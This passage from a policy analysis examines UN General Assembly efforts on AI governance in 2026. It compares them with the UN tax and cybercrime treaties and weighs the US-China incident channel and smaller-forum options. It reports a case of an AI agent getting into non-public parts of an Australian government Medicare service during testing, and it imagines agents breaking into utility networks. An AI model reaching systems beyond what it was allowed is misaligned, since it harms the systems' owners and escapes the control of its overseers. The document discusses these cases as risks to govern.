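| Would it commit states? | Yes, "committing the international community" | It would recommend, and 57 states voted against it |
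| To do what? | Develop a framework for governing AI worldwide | Support the Panel and the Dialogue, and build developing countries' capacity |
| Which AI? | Its operation, development and spread, with no stated exception | Non-military uses, mainly in development |
| By when? | A statement during the session; no date for the framework | No framework, so no date for one |

The biggest difference is in what states would do, because a government that supports the Panel and the Dialogue agrees only to let experts keep writing reports and diplomats keep meeting. It could vote for that every year without ever discussing a rule on testing or incident reports. To meet Nkosi's request, the draft would have had to say that members agreed to start work on a framework, even if it set no deadline or legal form.

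Nothing in the accounts of the 13 paragraphs suggests that the draft committed the Assembly to a global framework. If it had, Russia would have presented the commitment as the draft's main achievement, and the United States would have made it the main target of its speech. Instead, Russia assured the committee that the draft did not create duplicate processes. Negotiations on a framework would have been a new process, and opponents would have asked how it related to the consultations planned for 2027.

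The draft comes closer to some of Ramaphosa's proposals to BRICS. Its passages on technological capacity and digital sovereignty roughly match his call for investment in sovereign AI capacity, though the reports mention no new funding. South Africa and Russia may also mean different things by sovereignty. Ramaphosa wanted developing countries to have the means to build and check AI themselves, whereas Russia often uses "digital sovereignty" to mean a state's control over the internet and data within its borders.

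The reported provisions include none of his other four elements, such as independent evaluation and incident reporting. The committee's text is closer to the Assembly's earlier resolutions on capacity-building than to the worries about AI agents that dominated the Security Council's meeting.

Even as a first step towards a framework, the draft would add little, because the Assembly had already set up both bodies in 2025.

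### Military AI

The Assembly deals with military AI separately, mainly through its First Committee, which handles disarmament. It had adopted two resolutions on the subject in the previous session. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, they called on states to work together to identify the dangers of military AI and devise safeguards. One urged national, regional and global efforts to address the opportunities and challenges, and authorised the Secretary-General to organise three days of talks.

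The United States and Russia both opposed these resolutions. They took opposite sides in the November vote, but neither had wanted the Assembly to take up the uses of AI that the Russian draft leaves out. A framework as broad as Nkosi's wording would therefore have had to overcome resistance from both countries. The reports on the November vote do not mention a new text on military AI.

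## Would a commitment by the Assembly lead to working rules?

The statement Nkosi wanted would not have been binding, but General Assembly resolutions have led to treaty talks on tax and cybercrime in recent years. The tax talks have continued without the United States, so they give some idea of what AI negotiations without it might look like.

### How the African Group got tax talks

Wealthy countries had long shaped international tax rules, mainly through the OECD. The African Group wanted to move that work to the UN, and it started with a modest text. In resolution 77/244 of 30 December 2022, adopted without a vote, the Assembly agreed to begin discussions on tax cooperation, including the possibility of developing a framework. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on the options before the next session.

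This promise was weaker than the one Nkosi asked for, since governments agreed only to discuss whether to have a framework. But a report was now due by a fixed date. Published in 2023, it offered three options: a binding convention with detailed rules, a framework convention, or a non-binding framework. The African Group chose the framework convention. On 22 December 2023 the Assembly voted 111 to 46, with 10 abstentions, to have a committee of governments write the negotiators' instructions, called terms of reference, by August 2024.

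That committee finished on time. Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, then presented the result to the Second Committee, which approved it on 27 November 2024 by 125 votes to 9, with 46 abstentions, according to Regfollower, a tax news site. The United States, Britain and Japan were among the nine. The vote on the paragraph that adopted the terms of reference was closer, at 119 to 48. So about forty governments opposed the core of the text but did not vote against the whole, perhaps because they expected to lose and wanted good relations in later talks. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions.

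The opponents' arguments were much like those against Russia's AI draft two years later. The American delegate said the talks would duplicate negotiations elsewhere, and New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, regretted that the text did not mention consensus. Britain complained that the terms of reference included none of its six proposed changes. The talks went ahead anyway because the African Group had the votes.

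*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a negotiation of three years and nine sessions. The negotiators are writing a framework convention and two protocols, which are separate agreements attached to it. One protocol covers taxes on services sold across borders, including digital services, and the other covers tax disputes. The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and the final texts are due at the Assembly in September 2027. Even if the texts arrive on time, they will come almost five years after the first resolution, and no country will have ratified them yet.

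The treaty's content may also disappoint its supporters. In *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt and tax, welcomes the progress in the latest draft but says vital parts are still missing, including a way to ensure compliance and deal with uncooperative jurisdictions. Campaigners tend to find drafts too weak, but the same gap would matter a great deal in an AI treaty, because a single country that ignored the rules could host a dangerous developer.

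### How Russia got a cybercrime convention

With resolution 74/247, Russia skipped the stage of discussing options and proposed a committee to write a convention on cybercrime. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 27 December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. That majority was enough to start treaty talks because the text called for them. Russia's AI draft got the same number of votes in committee in November 2026, but it did not call for treaty talks.

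The Assembly set the timetable and voting rules in May 2021, allowing negotiators to approve a text by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. Russia therefore needed many more supporters than it had in 2019. It circulated a complete draft treaty that summer, but the final convention differs considerably from that draft. The negotiations ran from 2022 to 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. The Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, this time without a vote.

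Britain, France and Australia voted against the 2019 resolution but were among the 72 states that signed the resulting convention in Hanoi in October 2025. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, notes that the United States did not sign but had not ruled it out. A government's vote against starting talks therefore does not reliably predict whether it will sign the resulting agreement, especially if it helps to write the text.

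However, the convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. The Global Initiative expected this not to take long. By July 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three refused to be bound by the paragraph that lets one state take another to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected three whole articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images shared without consent.

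States could weaken an AI treaty in the same way. A government might accept a duty to test powerful models but opt out of the clause that lets foreigners check the tests. Negotiators can forbid such opt-outs, though some governments would then stay out altogether.

### What South Africa's request lacked

| What moved the talks | Tax | Cybercrime | South Africa's AI request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft resolution | From the African Group, 2022 | From Russia, 2019 | None published |
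| A first task | A report on the options | Writing a convention | None |
| A negotiating committee | Mandate agreed in December 2024 | Set up in December 2019 | None |
| A deadline for the result | September 2027 | The Assembly session that ended in September 2024 | None for the framework |
| A majority | 119 to 9 for the negotiating mandate | 79 to 60 for the committee | Untested |

South Africa had a political aim and a rough date for the statement, but its call included nothing that would have required anyone to start work. The 2022 tax resolution shows that a page of text could have been enough. In it, the Assembly could have asked the Secretary-General to compare a treaty, a framework convention and a set of principles, and put his report on the agenda of its next session. South Africa belongs to the African Group, so its diplomats had seen this approach succeed.

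A large majority alone would not have been enough. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, a much wider margin than for either tax or cybercrime. The Assembly asked for a report and received one, but in May 2025 governments were still holding informal consultations. The main talks take place in Geneva under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block negotiations there. The resolution did not give a different committee a mandate to negotiate, so those powers could still block progress after the vote.

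A non-binding text can start a binding process, but the tax and cybercrime examples do not show how often this happens, because people remember the resolutions that led to binding negotiations. A better test would be to take every Assembly text since about 2000 that promised a new framework and compare those that named a negotiating body and a deadline with those that did not. For AI, the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact will be an earlier test. If governments end the review without deciding who will negotiate what, a promise made in 2026 will probably have changed little.

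### The tax talks after the United States left

The US delegation walked out of the tax talks on 3 February 2025, while the committee was settling its procedures, and invited other governments to do the same. The talks continued, and by August 2026 negotiators were working from formal drafts of all three agreements. The US objection to global AI governance would therefore not necessarily stop the Assembly from opening negotiations or finishing a text.

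It is less certain whether the text would work. Tax is a fairly favourable case, because a government can tax a sale to its own residents wherever the seller is based. But a new treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. South Africa has had a tax treaty with the United States since the 1990s, and the new convention could not change that treaty without American consent. Eurodad and its allies worry that both draft protocols rely heavily on such bilateral treaties, and they want clauses to stop the protocols from locking countries into the present system.

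AI is harder to regulate because the country where a company sells a model can set conditions for the sale, but much of the risk arises earlier, while the company is training and testing the model. For example, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an agent got into an Australian government database in June 2026 during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The model reached non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' individual records. Only the United States could have inspected the laboratory beforehand.

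### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have made their own arrangement for incidents of this kind. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the agreement in three sentences. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still valued steps that could keep problems from escalating.

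A channel like this is useful because the two governments could easily misread an accident. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agent. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who compared the idea with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that the United States and China still had no shared criteria for when to send an alert and no common understanding of how to respond.

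In mid-November the public documents did not say who would staff the channel either. Without a definition of a serious incident, each government can decide afterwards that an embarrassing accident was too small to report. The UN would have the same problem with a global reporting duty, which is one reason Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition.

The dialogue might develop further. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That overlaps with what Ramaphosa wanted from BRICS, but exchanging practices does not oblige companies to test their models. Trump had also said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

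The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but a single financial news site is weak evidence for such a change of position. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. A day later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, they went beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed on a subject that the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue are not allowed to discuss.

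For South Africa, the main weakness of the arrangement is that it covers only two countries. If an American AI agent damaged a water system in Durban, the channel would not require anyone to tell Pretoria. But the two governments could later open their definitions and alerts to other countries, and a global framework would work much better if they did.

### What other countries could do without them

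Countries that do not host the leading developers still buy a lot of AI. A health ministry or a public electricity company can refuse to buy a model until independent evaluators have tested it, and can require the seller to report serious incidents within a few days. Governments can usually put such terms in a contract without passing a new law. But the terms protect only the buyer, and a seller may refuse to deal with a small customer that insists on them.

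Joint purchasing would help with that. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing a model for one country's tests costs a company $5 million and that it expects to earn $2 million there. The company will not prepare the model. If ten such countries accept the same test, the company still spends $5 million but can earn $20 million. The countries would have to agree on the test and trust whoever carried it out. A framework could settle both, even if the United States and China stayed outside it.

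Governments can also set conditions for the whole market, as the European Union does. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, and requires the developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice on how to comply, while Meta refused. This is good evidence that American companies will accept duties abroad that their own government has not imposed. But the EU's leverage comes from a market of about 450 million fairly rich people, and its members opposed the Russian draft. The 79 governments that supported the draft would have much less to bargain with.

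*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard, and that members refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. This would give outsiders a reason to join, and the organisation would not have to inspect every company. The scheme would work only if the members' markets were large enough, and members would have to do without some of the best AI models until the holdouts gave in.

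They might also face retaliation. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A smaller economy that refused to admit American models could expect similar treatment. A large group acting together would be harder to punish, which is a practical reason for a joint commitment of the kind Nkosi described.

Shared testing would provoke less opposition. Evaluators can test any model that is on sale, and can examine an open model in more depth because they can run it on their own computers. National AI safety institutes, including Kenya's, have already run joint tests in several languages. A similar group under the UN could publish results that every health ministry could use. Without the developer's agreement, however, it could not test a model before release, so it would find dangerous behaviour only after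 the public had access.

So rules without the leading AI countries could make products safer and give buyers better information, but they could do little about an accident inside an American or Chinese laboratory. How much that matters depends on where serious incidents start, and nobody has a complete record. If a public register showed that most involved models already on sale, such rules would cover much of the danger. If most began during training or internal tests, as in Australia, a framework would need to include the governments that can inspect the laboratories. The EU's experience should also show whether companies apply its safety measures worldwide, limit them to Europe or keep their best models out of the European market.

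### A forum for everyone or a smaller group

Cybercrime is a fairly direct comparison, because a smaller group had already written a treaty on it. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, adopted the Budapest Convention in November 2001 after about four years of negotiations that included the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* records that the convention took effect in July 2004. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026.

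The UN was not as slow by comparison as its reputation suggests. Its convention was adopted five years after the 2019 resolution, and the pandemic delayed the start. Nine months after each opened for signature, the UN convention had three ratifications and the Budapest Convention had one. The Budapest Convention could take effect sooner mainly because it needed five ratifications rather than 40. The drafters of an AI treaty can also choose a low number, but a treaty between five small countries would do little about frontier AI.

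At the rate the Scientific Panel reported, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle would double between eight and fifteen times over five years of negotiation, so a capability threshold in the first draft would be useless by the last. This is a strong argument for a framework convention, whichever forum writes it.

The argument for including everyone is that governments are more willing to follow rules they helped to write. India stayed out of the Budapest Convention partly because it had no part in drafting it, but signed the UN convention on 25 September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Yet seven African countries, including Cameroon, Tunisia and Rwanda, have joined the Budapest Convention since late 2023 without having negotiated it. South Africa did help to draft it and signed in 2001, but had still not ratified it more than two decades later. Taking part in drafting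 a treaty evidently helps, but it does not guarantee that a country will join and is not always necessary.

Wider participation can also weaken an agreement's content. Human rights groups and technology companies criticised the UN cybercrime convention because they feared authoritarian governments would use it to obtain data about journalists and dissidents. In talks on AI, governments that disagree about surveillance might settle for wording that permits nearly everything.

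Smaller groups can exclude countries. Britain wants to seek common AI principles through the G20, of which South Africa is a founding member. But in November 2025 Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Miami, and the other members could do little about it. No host can exclude a UN member from the General Assembly in this way, which gives South Africa a better argument for using the Assembly than any general theory of legitimacy.

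Researchers disagree less about the choice than politicians do, because many researchers want several forums at once. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, argued that rivalry between states makes a powerful central AI institution unlikely, and that governments would do better to strengthen and coordinate existing bodies. In October 2026, the Center on International Cooperation looked back on high-level week and saw coalitions of like-minded states, the deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes all proceeding at the same time. It suggested that these efforts might eventually come together at the UN.

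Some of the technical work suits small groups for reasons other than speed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that ways of verifying agreements and common safety protocols were among the more suitable areas for rivals to share research without giving away dangerous abilities or secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' ability to check each other's compliance may determine whether an agreement is politically possible. The states with the most advanced models and chips have to help develop those checks, because inspectors need to work in their laboratories and data centres. A committee of 193 governments is a poor place to design the checks, though it could later decide whether they are fair.

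The UN can still work quickly when governments do not have to negotiate the text. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the Scientific Panel had published a detailed account of the July break-in at Hugging Face by the time the Assembly opened in September. The Panel's members come from every region, and this did not prevent competent, timely work. Getting governments to agree on a response would have been slower.

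A small group that includes the United States and China should probably work out tests and incident alerts, while the Assembly decides how everyone else can use them and who pays. This would give South Africa less influence over the original design than Nkosi's request implied, and it would fail if the two powers kept the results to themselves.

Defining a serious AI incident would be a good test of this view, because both the dialogue between the United States and China and the UN consultations in May 2027 could try to do it. Researchers could then compare how long each took, how many governments adopted each definition and whether companies reported more incidents as a result. If the United States and China still had no definition by then and used one produced by the UN, the case for starting with a small group would be much weaker.
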